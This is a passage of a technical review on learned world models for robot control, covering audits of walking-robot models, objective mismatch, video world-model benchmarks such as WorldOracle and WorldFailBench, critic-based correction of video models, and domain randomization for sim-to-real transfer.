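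Each head also predicts a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the noise in its output, but $\sigma$ doesn't measure the robot's noise because the training loss pushes it towards zero. The code draws a sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the recorded value $y$. If $\mu$ is the predicted mean, the average penalty is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the robot is. The released code never uses $\sigma$ to train the policy, so the policy is unaffected, but a reader of the original paper could mistake the small values for evidence that the robot has little noise.

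### Data without falls

Singh next trained policies inside the rebuilt networks and tested them in MuJoCo on a hand-built model of ANYmal D based on the manufacturer's description. The original paper's walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this simulation, so the simulated robot can be controlled. A policy trained in the released network fell in 10% of episodes. Policies trained in three of the rebuilt networks fell in every episode, although their returns inside the learned networks were about twice as high (3.8 to 5.1, against 2.1 for the policy trained in the released network).

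None of the 10,000 recorded steps contains a fall, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode learned to predict that the robot would stay up. In the model, at most 0.2% of the policies' episodes ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave the networks the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

A network trained only on trotting gives a policy no penalty for losing balance. While it learns, a policy tries movements that lean the robot further than any in the recordings. On a real robot the attempt would end there, and the lost reward would steer the policy away from such movements. The network instead continues the episode, and if the predicted speed happens to match the command, the policy gets a high reward and leans further. The states and commands that the failed policies reached in the model were 6.6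 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original paper's policy. For the policy trained in the released network, the ratio was 1.9. Ross and Bagnell's mismatch factor describes the same danger, and here it grew large during a single training run.

The disagreement penalty alone did not fix this. Singh rebuilt the network with five heads, using the same recording, and trained two policies in it. One stood still and the other fell in every episode.

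More varied data were not enough either. Singh generated 6 million steps in MuJoCo, about half from the original paper's policy and the rest from worse policies, heavy noise and random motion. As a policy learned inside a five-headed network trained on these data, its average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. The heads disagreed so much that the penalty for disagreement outweighed the reward for walking. If each step brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.5, the best policy ends the episode immediately.

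That experiment is weak evidence against large datasets because Singh later found two mistakes in its training: the loss gave too little weight to body tilt and vertical speed, and the network had seen only about a tenth of the data, once. It does show that a penalty weight that works for one network can work very badly for another, since the new networks' heads disagreed two to four times as much as the released network's.

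### Better predictions, worse policies

The most surprising result came from slightly changing the network that worked. Singh made 18 copies of the released network and trained each a little further on MuJoCo data, varying the number of training steps, the learning rate and the mix of data. Singh then trained two or three policies in each copy and scored how closely they followed the commanded speed in MuJoCo, with zero for every step after a fall. On this scale, the original authors' policy scored 0.94, standing still scored 0.07, and the policies trained in the unchanged network scored 0.61 and 0.57.

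All 18 further-trained copies of the released network predicted the MuJoCo robot better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. In 13 of them, most policies scored below 0.15. Five further training steps at the original learning rate usually did no harm, but every copy given 20 or more failed. At a tenth of that rate, copies tolerated 80 steps but not 160. The three copies with the smallest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the smallest eight-step error, and each group's average score was close to that for standing still.

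Researchers call this *objective mismatch*, a term from the title of a 2020 paper by Nathan Lambert and colleagues. A model is trained to match recordings accurately but is used to produce good control, and it can do well at one and badly at the other. In the linear example with $a=1.2$, a mild case, the model forecast badly and still gave a nearly optimal controller. Singh's copies are the opposite case, with accurate forecasts but poor controllers.

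Singh does not know why they failed. Part of the reason may be that the copies forgot what falls look like, but copies trained on mixed data, which included noisy and failed motion, did no better. The penalty is another possible cause. In copies with five further steps on walking data, the heads disagreed about as much as in the released network. In all the others they disagreed more, which increases the policy's penalty for walking. Singh has not tested this explanation.

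Accuracy over longer rollouts was a better guide to walking, but the evidence is weak. The rank correlation between 100-step error and walking was 0.16, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.65, which is compatible with no relation. Running the original authors' policy inside each network predicted the scores of newly trained policies much better. The policy's command tracking and the disagreement between the network's heads during these runs each had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those scores. In this test the policy reacts to predicted states, whereas recorded commands are replayed unchanged. However, the test requires a policy that already works, and because all 19 networks descend from one network, it may only have measured how far each had moved from that original.

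Singh tested one robot with one gait on flat ground, in a physics model Singh built, with no hardware. The policies trained for only 500 updates, and even the best fell in 31% to 45% of the longer test's episodes. Singh planned the main statistical tests of which accuracy measure best predicts walking in advance, and they were inconclusive. The 13 failures in 18 are still hard to attribute to chance, because they correlate with the amount of further training.

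### Motion that ignores friction

An average error can also hide the loss of a physical effect that success depends on. *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) tests for such a loss in DreamerV3, which had learned to control a simulated two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. The researchers multiplied the simulator's friction by each of 13 factors between 0.1 and 1.7. The walker's reward in the simulator fell from about 650 at a factor of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1, because its feet no longer gripped the ground.

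At each friction value, the world model received five observations from the simulator and predicted the rest of a 64-step rollout, 1.6 seconds in all. Schäfer and colleagues compared each change in the body's height with the change expected at constant vertical velocity. In the simulator, each footfall caused a sharp departure from constant velocity, and the average departure was larger on slippery ground. The model's rollouts lacked these spikes, and their average departure stayed the same at all friction values, within statistical error. The model's rollouts did change when noise disturbed the joint readings, so the measure could detect some changes.

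A model trained only with normal friction cannot learn how ice affects motion. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another model with a new friction value in every episode, but its predictions showed no detectable dependence on friction either.

This control is less conclusive than it looks. Five observations cover an eighth of a second, less than one stride, which may be too short to show how slippery the ground is. The simulator's own response was also weaker for the retrained walker, so the difference between model and simulator was within the margin of error. The experiment covers one simple walker, and its main measure includes only vertical motion, although a check on the joint angles gave similar results.

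The policy trained together with the model that had seen varied friction in its data earned an average reward of 930 over the whole range and did not collapse at any value. Dreamer trains its policy on predicted rollouts, so a world model can fail to show friction by this measure and still produce a policy that copes with it. This is probably partly because the rollouts start from recorded states, which carry the effects of real slipping into the training. A peg that starts to slide at 6.0 newtons instead of 6.2 leaves no such room for error, and a policy could not learn how hard to push from a model that predicts the same motion at any friction.

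When Schäfer and colleagues trained the walker's policy on 64-step rollouts instead of the usual 15, its reward reached about 400 instead of 955, and training was unstable. They do not claim that the missing friction caused this. Because 100-step rollouts worked for ANYmal D, the result suggests that the usable rollout length depends on how the model was trained.

### Planning with a model that is accurate but short-sighted

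World models have a very different weakness when a robot plans with them. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested world models that work on camera images. They used 16 simulated manipulation tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. A fixed, pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a smaller network learns how actions change the list. The planner tries many action sequences and prefers the one whose predicted states come closest to an image of the finished task.

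| success rate | no new observations | new observation after every step |
|---|---|---|
| five-step rollouts | 23% | 30% |
| thirty-step rollouts | 36% | 52% |

The thirty-step planner used six times as much computation. With the same budget as the five-step planner, it reached 47% with feedback.

Feedback removed most of the effect of a wrong model in the linear examples, but with short rollouts it added only seven points here. Feedback corrects the robot's estimate of where things are, but the problem here is how the planner scores its options. For example, if a peg lies beside the plate, the gripper must first move away from the hole to pick it up, which increases the distance to the goal image. With a rollout of only five steps, the planner gives this detour a bad score even though the model predicts it correctly.

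Alrasheed and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. With five-step rollouts and a target five steps away, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes. With a target twenty steps away, it succeeded in 41%, compared with 40% using the learned model, so removing every prediction error made almost no difference at that distance.

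The result was different for near targets. When an expert's run supplied an intermediate goal five steps ahead, planning with the learned model succeeded in 76% of episodes, compared with 92% for the simulator. This 16-point gap is a rough upper estimate of the loss from prediction errors, since the two planners also measured distance differently. With an untrained model and the same intermediate goals, planning succeeded in 0.8% of episodes, so most of the learned model's success came from its learned dynamics.

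A predictor 81 times larger had lower prediction errors but could not rank actions for targets any further away than the smaller one could. This is another case of objective mismatch, though a harmless one, since the extra accuracy didn't help the planner but didn't hurt it either.

The world model also helped when it only had to choose among actions proposed by another model. Alrasheed and colleagues had a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns images and an instruction into robot actions, suggest eight action sequences at a time, and the world model picked one. Success rose from 65% to 77%, again with nearby goals from an expert's run. Choosing among eight plausible options leaves little room to exploit the world model's errors, as with the short list of trained policies in the previous section. On tasks with new objects or movements, where all eight suggestions were poor,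 success stayed near zero.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), like TD-MPC, plans only three steps ahead and adds a learned value for the final state. That value can be high when a gripper has moved away from the hole to fetch the peg, whereas a score based on distance to the goal image would be poor. The planner takes five action sequences from a trained policy and improves each with one gradient step through the model. This requires 15 predictions per action, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner it replaces.

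On 24 simulated control tasks, Spieler and Behnke's planner improved on the underlying policy and could outperform the sampling planner. By contrast, the gradient planner of Agrawal and colleagues found plans that worked only in the model. Spieler and Behnke's planner starts close to the policy's own actions and changes them little. It also subtracts a penalty from its estimate of future reward when several learned value functions disagree. The uncertainty-aware walking model also penalizes disagreement, but about the next state.

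### What one-step accuracy predicts

Singh compared 97 networks to see whether a quick test on recorded data predicts how accurate a model will be over the 100 steps used in policy training. Across all 97, the rank correlation with 100-step error was 0.32 for one-step error and 0.84 for eight-step error. The one-step correlation was 0.89 among compressed copies of existing networks, but −0.50 among the 57 networks that differed in how Singh had trained them, so in that group networks with lower one-step error tended to have higher 100-step error.

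One-step accuracy thus seems a reasonable way to rank versions of the same network, but even there it understates the damage from removing weights. Singh removed 30% of a network's weights and measured how much of its advantage over a forecast of no change remained. The network kept 90% of that advantage one step ahead and 39% at 100 steps, but at 368 steps it was worse than the forecast of no change. It recovered after 500 more rounds of training.

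The evidence supports using one-step accuracy to screen out broken models, but not to rank the rest by the quality of the policies they train. A model that fails badly one step ahead is unlikely to train a good policy, as tests of the heavily compressed networks confirmed. Among the 18 further-trained copies, however, some with lower one-step error trained worse policies. One-step error averages over states that a different policy visited, and Singh's measure also weights 45 numbers equally. Slightly better predictions of many joint speeds can therefore outweigh a worse prediction of the tilt that precedes a fall.

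A team that already has a working policy can run it inside a new model before training anything. A team building its first model has no such policy, and Singh found no easy replacement, so it has to train a policy and try it in the best simulator available.

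## Comparisons of predicted and recorded robot behaviour

Engineers use recordings of real robots to test a world model against reality, rather than against a simulator as in the previous section. They give the model the first camera image from a real run and the actions the robot then took, have it predict the rest of the video, and compare the prediction with the recording.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on seven video world models with 335 recorded episodes. In 235 of them, a real two-armed robot picks up fruit, hangs towels, pours coloured water or pulls drawers, and in the other 100 a person does the same tasks by hand. A person controlled the robot remotely in 175 episodes, and a trained policy controlled it in 60. The human-operated episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts each, of which about 40% fail. These failures are essential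 because a model that always predicts success would do well on recordings of skilled operators.

Before the test, Duan and colleagues trained five of the models further on recordings of the robots. For one robot, the AgiBot G2, they collected 1,779 new one-minute episodes, in which about a fifth of the attempts fail. Three models predicted the human hands without any such preparation (one model took both tests). Each prediction received scores from 0 to 100 on four measures:

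- **Outcome.** After each attempt, a vision-language model lists facts that are visible in the real image, for example that the banana is on the table, and checks which of them hold in the predicted image.
- **Position.** Software matches patches of the arm and the objects between the real and the predicted image and measures how far apart they are.
- **Appearance.** This score compares the pixels inside the outlines of the arm and the objects and ignores the background.
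- **Agreement across cameras.** For models that predict several camera views, this score shows whether the arm is in the right place in all three.

### Arms and objects

In the first 30 seconds of the AgiBot episodes, the models Cosmos 3 and IRASim scored 89.4 and 78.8 for arm position, but 45.4 and 29.1 for object position. Every model did better on arms than on objects, with both robots and with human hands. This is expected, since the input commands nearly determine where the arm goes, while the object's motion depends on contact.

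A prediction can score well for position and still get the outcome wrong. In one drawer episode, the predicted arm followed the real one closely and scored 80.8 for position, but the prediction left open a drawer that the real robot had closed, so the outcome score was 0. Conversely, another prediction correctly showed a yellow towel in the gripper and scored 100 for outcome, but only 9.7 for position because the arm and towel took a different path from the real ones.

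Longer predictions were worse for all five robot models. The table gives the average of the outcome, position and appearance scores on the human-operated AgiBot episodes.

| model | first 30 seconds | whole episode, about two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Cosmos 3 ranked second over 30 seconds but was level with the worst over two minutes, while IRASim rose from the bottom group to a clear second place. The short test therefore did not predict which model would come second on long tasks. Compounding error explains part of the decline, and the scoring probably explains another part, because a fruit that the model puts in the wrong basket counts as wrong in every later image until the robot moves it.

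GE-Sim 2.0 may follow the arm so well because it draws the arm's planned motion into each camera image before it predicts. Its pretraining on an earlier AgiBot robot could also explain this, and Duan and colleagues warn that their comparison cannot separate the two explanations. In the first 30 seconds, its lead over the next best model was 19.9 points on the AgiBot robot they tested and 6.8 points on the other robot, the YAM.

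When people chose between two predictions, they agreed with these scores 88% to 93% of the time. In a stricter check on 40 attempts, the researchers replaced each final image with the one from the previous attempt and scored only the fact that had changed between them. If that fact was false in the earlier image, the outcome score should have dropped to almost zero, but it fell by 68% on average. Either the vision-language model overlooked some of the changes, or some of the facts were already true in the earlier image. If it overlooked changes, a wrong prediction can still receive credit.

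The position score is also too coarse for assembly. A patch gets full marks for distance if it lies within 30 pixels of its true position. If an image 640 pixels wide shows one metre of table, 30 pixels are 47 mm, almost 2,000 times the 0.025 mm that the tight peg in the earlier examples can shift. *WorldOracle* tests whether a model predicts that the gripper misses the fruit, but it cannot test whether a model predicts that a peg will jam.

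### Grasps that never happened

In one of the fruit episodes, the real gripper closes but misses the fruit. Given the same commands, the model predicts a video in which the fruit rises with the gripper, an error researchers call a hallucinated grasp.

The training data probably explain most of this error, as they did for the walking networks that had never seen a fall. Skilled operators don't lift until they have a grip, so a network can predict their recordings well by learning that objects rise when a closed gripper rises, without learning to detect whether the fingers touch the object. A near miss and a firm grasp may also look almost the same in a small image as the fingers close.

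A learned video model may show a robot picking up a piece of fruit when the real grasp would fail. Success rates measured inside such a model are too high, and a policy trained inside it gets the full reward for careless grasps. A policy that reacts to the predicted images sees the fruit in the gripper and starts to carry it, whereas on the real robot it would have seen an empty gripper and could have tried again.

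In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for hallucinated grasps in predictions of actions that no robot had carried out. They shifted the final gripper position in recorded runs of an AgiBot robot and had six models predict 160 of the altered runs. These runs have no recording of the true result, so three people judged whether each predicted video contained a visible error, such as an object rising after a missed grasp.

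After ordinary training on recordings, Li and colleagues' own model followed the commanded arm path better than four earlier models, but 77 of its 160 videos showed an error in how the robot and the objects interacted. They then trained a vision-language model on human labels of such errors and used its judgements as a reward for the world model, on both recorded and altered actions. This reduced the number of faulty videos to 10, a large improvement over ordinary training. The best competitor, GE-Sim 2.0, had 12, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

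This test measures whether a video is plausible, which is a weaker standard than matching what the real robot would do. If the gripper only just reaches the object, videos of a miss and of a grasp can both look right, and only a real run would show which is accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may also favour a physically wrong video if the arm hides the contact from the camera.

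### What a replay leaves out

*WorldOracle* replays recorded actions, which were responses to the real scene. Suppose the operator misses a pear after 12 seconds and reaches for it again after 15. If the model predicts that the first grasp worked, the replay still makes the gripper reach for a pear that, in the prediction, it already holds. No policy would do this, so the rest of the episode tests the model in a situation that would never arise in use.

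Replaying recorded actions can make a model look worse than it is, because there is no feedback to correct small drifts. It can also make a model look better, because recorded actions do not exploit the model's errors as a policy trained inside it does. The 60 episodes with a trained policy contain hesitation, jitter and corrections that a human operator would not produce, but they are still recordings of an old policy. On those episodes, IRASim scored 62 for outcomes and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57, each with a margin of error of about 7, so the model that followed the arm far better was not better at predicting what happened to the objects.

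### Ranking policies

In Singh's audit, prediction accuracy failed to show which networks would train good walking policies. Engineers who want a world model for choosing between policies can test that use directly. They run several policies both in the model and in a reference environment, which may be a real robot or a simulator, and compare the success rates. If $p_j$ is the success rate of policy $j$ in the reference environment, $q_j$ its rate in the model, and bars mark averages, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation

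$$r = \frac{\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)(q_j-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (q_j-\bar q)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates is 1 if the predicted rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. A model that overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points still gets 1, so correlation can show that a model ranks policies in the wrong order but not that it overestimates them all. Researchers usually also report the average size of the error.

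Early comparisons used hand-built simulators. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2020) tested the same navigation policies on a wheeled robot in a real room and in a simulated scan of that room. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, partly because the simulator let a robot slide along any wall it hit. Policies had learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot got stuck. Better simulator settings raised the correlation to 0.84. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) extended the comparison to robot arms. It matched the simulated arm's response to the real arm's, placed photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects, and found a strong correlation. Later systems such as WorldEval and WorldGym replaced the simulator with a video world model.

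A high correlation between predicted and recorded success rates can hide wrong rankings of policies if it pools several tasks. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of runs on an easy task, and in 30% and 20% on a hard one. A model predicts 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 20% and 30% on the hard one. It ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, but the correlation over all four pairs is 0.95 because it correctly predicts much lower success rates on the hard task.

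In *DreamTrue*, Li and colleagues gave their model the actions that four policies had produced on three simulated tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. People judged from the predicted videos whether each run succeeded, and their judgements were compared with the outcomes recorded in the simulator. Over the 24 combinations of task, version and policy, the rank correlation between predicted and simulated success rates was 0.937. The average error in the success rate was 7.1 percentage points, against 12.9 for a baseline model that overestimated weak policies most. Each combination had only ten runs, so one misjudged run changes its success rate by ten points. The predicted rates were almost unbiased overall, which suggests that training against visible errors had not simply taught the model to predict failure. But the correlation was calculated across all tasks, so it does not show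 how well the model ranks policies within a single task. The test also did not show whether the predicted images were good enough for a policy to act on, because the actions had been produced beforehand.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test. The policy chooses an action from a predicted image, the model predicts the next image from that action, and this repeats until the task ends. The same policy also runs from the same start in a reference environment. Most of the benchmark uses simulators for this, with 20 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin and ten one-armed tasks in LIBERO. Two tasks, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes, use a real G1 humanoid robot. The correlations below are computed across five policies within each RoboTwin task and then averaged over the tasks, so predicting which tasks are hard does not raise them.

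| | success rates | how often policies fail at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| simulator, run a second time | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 |

In the first row, repeated simulator runs agreed closely, so chance variation between runs does not explain the models' poor results. Of the seven models, only DW05 was somewhat useful for ranking policies, and none could predict which policies fail at which stage of a task.

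The second column matters to an engineer who wants to improve a policy. In a task where the robot sorts three blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of its simulator runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would work on placing, although the policy failed more often at grasping.

### The edge of what a policy can do

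Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models reproduce the conditions under which a policy stops working. They moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and selected pairs of neighbouring conditions where the policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. Some of these large differences could be luck, so they measured the success rates again with new random seeds. The seven models each predicted the size of the change for 60 such pairs in RoboTwin, and 400 of the 420 predictions were too small.

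In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

The test is somewhat harsh because each model ran only at the two chosen conditions, which for position are 4 cm apart. A model that predicted the collapse at 8 cm instead of 4 cm would score as badly as one that predicted no collapse, although the first would be much more useful. Either model would still mislead an engineer about whether the policy is safe at 6 cm.

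Models sometimes underestimate a policy's success. On a LIBERO task in which the robot puts a book into a holder, turning the book by ten degrees reduced true success from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% for both positions. On another LIBERO task, three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18% to 36% of simulator runs, but in at least 98% of DreamDojo runs. Such errors can lead an engineer to discard a good policy.

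The evidence from the real humanoid is weaker. Zhang and colleagues ran four versions of a policy about 50 times on each task and compared the kinds of failure with those that six models predicted. A2World's predicted differences between the policies correlated with the real ones at 0.51 for sweeping and −0.21 for the clothes. But with only four policies, unrelated numbers would give a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about half the time, so the frequencies of failure are a safer guide. The predicted share of runs that ended in each kind of failure was wrong by 9 to 24 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

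### Pixel losses and contact

Most video world models learn by reducing the difference between predicted and recorded images, either in pixels or in a compressed form. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, a contact region of 20 by 20 fills 0.6% of the area. An error of 30% of full brightness in every pixel of that region gives the same squared error as an error of 2.3% across the whole image. A slight improvement in the colour of the tablecloth therefore reduces the training error as much as getting the grasp right.

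*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) isolates the problem with artificial data. Each observation consists of 2 numbers that follow the robot's actions and 100 that are pure noise. A network trained to compress and reconstruct observations gives all 102 the same weight, and it recovers the two useful ones only if the compressed version is nearly as large as the original. When Scardecchia and Yang added a second training goal, rewarding compressed states that are predictable from one step to the next, the reconstructions were almost as good and the next compressed state was almost 50 times easier to predict.

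On recordings of a real robot arm, the same idea raised the correlation between the world model's evaluations of policies and the results of real trials by up to 0.45, though typical gains were smaller. Training the compression network to predict future pixels barely helped, which suggests that predicting further ahead is not enough if the loss still weights every pixel equally.

More data doesn't seem to solve the problem quickly either. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a hundredfold increase in video, to 30,000 hours, only slightly improved the prediction of object interactions. In the paper's own experiment, further training on pixels kept slowly reducing the pixel error, but the model soon stopped getting better at telling action sequences that succeed from those that fail.

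Timing also makes contact harder to learn. When a gripper closes, its fingers often hide the place where they touch the object, so the result of the grasp is visible only when the arm lifts, perhaps a second later. Many video models predict short blocks of frames, called chunks, and a loss computed separately on each chunk does not directly connect the lift with the grasp.

### Training a world model on the policy's own failures

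Liu and colleagues propose a remedy for both problems, which they apply to a video model that already exists:

1. **Record the policy.** They run the policy that they want to improve and keep the failures as well as the successes. In simulation this gave 2,500 runs for each group of tasks, and on the real robot 80 runs for each task.
2. **Predict several chunks in a row.** The model starts from a recorded image and follows the recorded actions for four chunks of 16 actions, 3.2 seconds in all in the simulator. Each chunk starts from the last image that the model itself predicted, so training includes the model's own mistakes.
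3. **Compare features.** A pretrained video network, V-JEPA 2, turns the predicted and the recorded video into lists of features that reflect how the scene changes more than how it looks.
4. **Train a critic.** This critic does not estimate a value, as the critic in reinforcement learning does. It is a network that receives the features of all four chunks together with the first image, the task and the actions, and learns to give recorded videos higher scores than predicted ones.
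5. **Correct the model.** Training changes the world model so that the critic scores its videos higher, while an ordinary image loss keeps them sharp.
6. **Train the policy.** The world model is now frozen. The policy makes eight attempts in it from the same start, a separate network judges from the video which attempts succeeded, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat the actions of the successful ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, they are left out of the update.

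If $z$ stands for the features of a recorded video, $\hat z$ for those of a predicted one, $c$ for the start, task and actions, and $D$ for the critic, the quantity that step 5 reduces is

$$\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\,[D(z,c)] - \mathbb{E}\,[D(\hat z,c)],$$

where $D$ may not change faster than its input. Under that limit, this maximum is the Wasserstein distance between the recorded and the predicted videos. In practice a penalty enforces the limit only roughly, so the critic gives an estimate of the distance.

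A simpler method would train the model to bring the features of each predicted video closer to those of its own recording. Like squared error in Jiang's analysis, this favours predicting an average of the possible outcomes. The critic instead compares whole distributions, so a model can score well by predicting each outcome with the right frequency.

Liu and colleagues compared the model's predictions with 500 new runs in the LIBERO simulator, 284 of which had succeeded. The model predicted a video from each run's actions, and the judging network scored how successful the video looked. The *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column is the average distance between the object's predicted and true positions in an image 256 pixels wide.

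| world model | AUROC | object position error |
|---|---|---|
| before the correction | 0.712 | 9.0 pixels |
| steps 1 and 2 with the image loss, no critic | 0.791 | 8.1 pixels |
| features pushed towards each recording | 0.813 | 7.2 pixels |
| critic that judges each chunk separately | 0.816 | 8.0 pixels |
| critic that judges four chunks together | 0.849 | 5.5 pixels |

The full method ranks a failed run above a successful one about half as often as the original model does, and its position error is 39.4% lower. More than half of the ranking gain came from the policy's own runs and from training the model on its own predictions, without the critic. Training on its own predictions had also helped the walking robot's world model. Most of the gain in position accuracy came from the critic. Training on eight chunks instead of four brought no further improvement. On longer tasks, with predictions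 of almost 26 seconds, the AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.665, so the corrected model still often ranked failed runs above successful ones.

The corrected model also overestimated the policy's success by less when the scene changed. In one test, a fixed policy placed a bowl on a plate in 17 of 25 simulator runs (68%) from familiar positions, and in none of 25 after the researchers moved the bowl outside the range of the training data. The original model predicted that the success rate would fall from 60% to 36%, while the corrected model predicted a fall from 64% to 4%.

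A model can pass such tests with a fixed policy and still have errors that a policy trained inside it learns to exploit. To check for this, Liu and colleagues took actions from three points in a policy's training in the model, replayed them in the simulator and compared each run's outcome in the model and the simulator. Agreement, on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose from 70 to 86 during training, compared with 63 to 80 for the uncorrected model. If the policy had been learning to exploit the model, agreement should have fallen. The test covers one simulated task, and outcomes still sometimes differed at the end of training.

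The real-robot trial tested three policies on four tasks: standing a bottle upright, putting a pen into a container, stacking three cups, and inserting a test tube into a rack. A two-armed robot attempted each task 50 times with each policy. The starting policy, which had learned from ten demonstrations per task, succeeded in 31% of attempts. Training it inside the uncorrected world model raised this to 39%, and training it inside the corrected one raised it to 51%.

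The 12-point advantage comes from 102 successes against 78 in 200 attempts each, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The evidence for single tasks is weaker. Test-tube insertion, the most similar of the four to putting a peg in a hole, succeeded 23 times against 18, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 50 attempts each. Both world models were trained on the same 80 recorded runs, so the extra data from the policy's failures cannot explain the difference between them.

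The trial leaves some doubt about why the method works. The prediction errors in the table come from the simulator, and the real robot supplied only success rates, so it is an inference that better predictions of real contact produced the better policies. None of the three policies learned directly from the successful runs among the 80, so the trial does not show how much a world model adds to the same recordings. The demonstrations and final trials also used the same five arrangements of objects for each task. Because the world model stays frozen while the policy changes, Liu and colleagues suggest that future versions alternate between improving the policy and recording new runs, as Ross and Bagnell's guarantee requires.

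## Robot trials of policies trained in randomized simulators

Liu and colleagues got better policies by making their world model more accurate. Engineers can also leave the model inaccurate and train the policy to tolerate its errors by varying the simulator so much that the policy cannot rely on any one version of it.

In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested a simple form of simulator randomization in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, using a simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm wide with eight infrared sensors. They measured how much the real sensors and motors varied around their average values, then ran the simulator without noise, with noise at the measured level, and with twice that level. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best of a population of candidates, produced neural network controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp.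 The researchers copied the controllers to the real robot and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| noise in the simulator | obstacle avoidance | light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| as measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure averages only five controllers, and the researchers assigned the scores by eye, so the table alone is modest evidence. The individual failures are more informative. In simulation, one controller from the noiseless simulator circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns varied, so it left this route and hit obstacles on the side where its controller was blind.

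Too much simulated noise caused a different failure. When one light-seeking robot faced the lamp, the readings of its two light sensors were slightly too low to drive it forward. The researchers had deliberately doubled the noise in the simulator, where random spikes lifted the readings often enough to keep the robot moving. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and approached the lamp very slowly. Like the earlier controller, this one had exploited a model error.

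### Domain randomization step by step

Sensor noise changes at every step, whereas a wrong friction value pushes every prediction the same way. To prepare a policy for wrong parameters, engineers therefore vary the parameters themselves. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did this for a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target on a table:

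1. They listed what the simulator might get wrong, including the mass of each arm segment, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass and friction, the height of the table, the time between actions and the sensor noise. This came to 95 parameters.
2. They gave each parameter a range. Arm segments weighed between a quarter and four times their nominal mass, and joint damping ran from 0.2 to 20 times its nominal value.
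3. At the start of each four-second attempt, the program drew a new simulator from these ranges. Masses and friction then stayed fixed until the attempt ended, while the sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step.
4. They trained one policy to do well on average over all the simulators. If $\mu$ stands for the parameters, $\rho$ for the distribution they come from and $V^\pi_\mu$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in simulator $\mu$, training looks for the policy with the highest $\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\,[V^\pi_\mu]$.
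5. They gave the policy a memory, in the form of a recurrent network that processes past observations and actions. The policy never receives $\mu$. The critic does, because only training needs it.

Memory helps because the parameters stay fixed during an attempt, so a policy can infer them from its early movements. If the peg presses on the wall of its hole with 20 newtons and training draws the friction coefficient from between 0.2 and 0.4, a policy that sees only a motionless peg has to push with 8 newtons every time to be sure of moving it. A policy with memory can start at 4 newtons and push harder until the peg moves.

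Peng and colleagues did little to match their simulator to the real arm, and the simulated and real arms followed clearly different paths when given the same commands.

| policy | simulator | real arm |
|---|---|---|
| randomized, recurrent memory | 91% | 25 of 28 |
| randomized, sees the last eight states and actions | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| randomized, no memory | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0 of 10 |

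The evidence for randomization is strong here. The evidence for recurrent memory is weaker, because the difference between 25 of 28 and 14 of 20 could be due to chance. Peng and colleagues also did not test a policy with memory trained in a single simulator.

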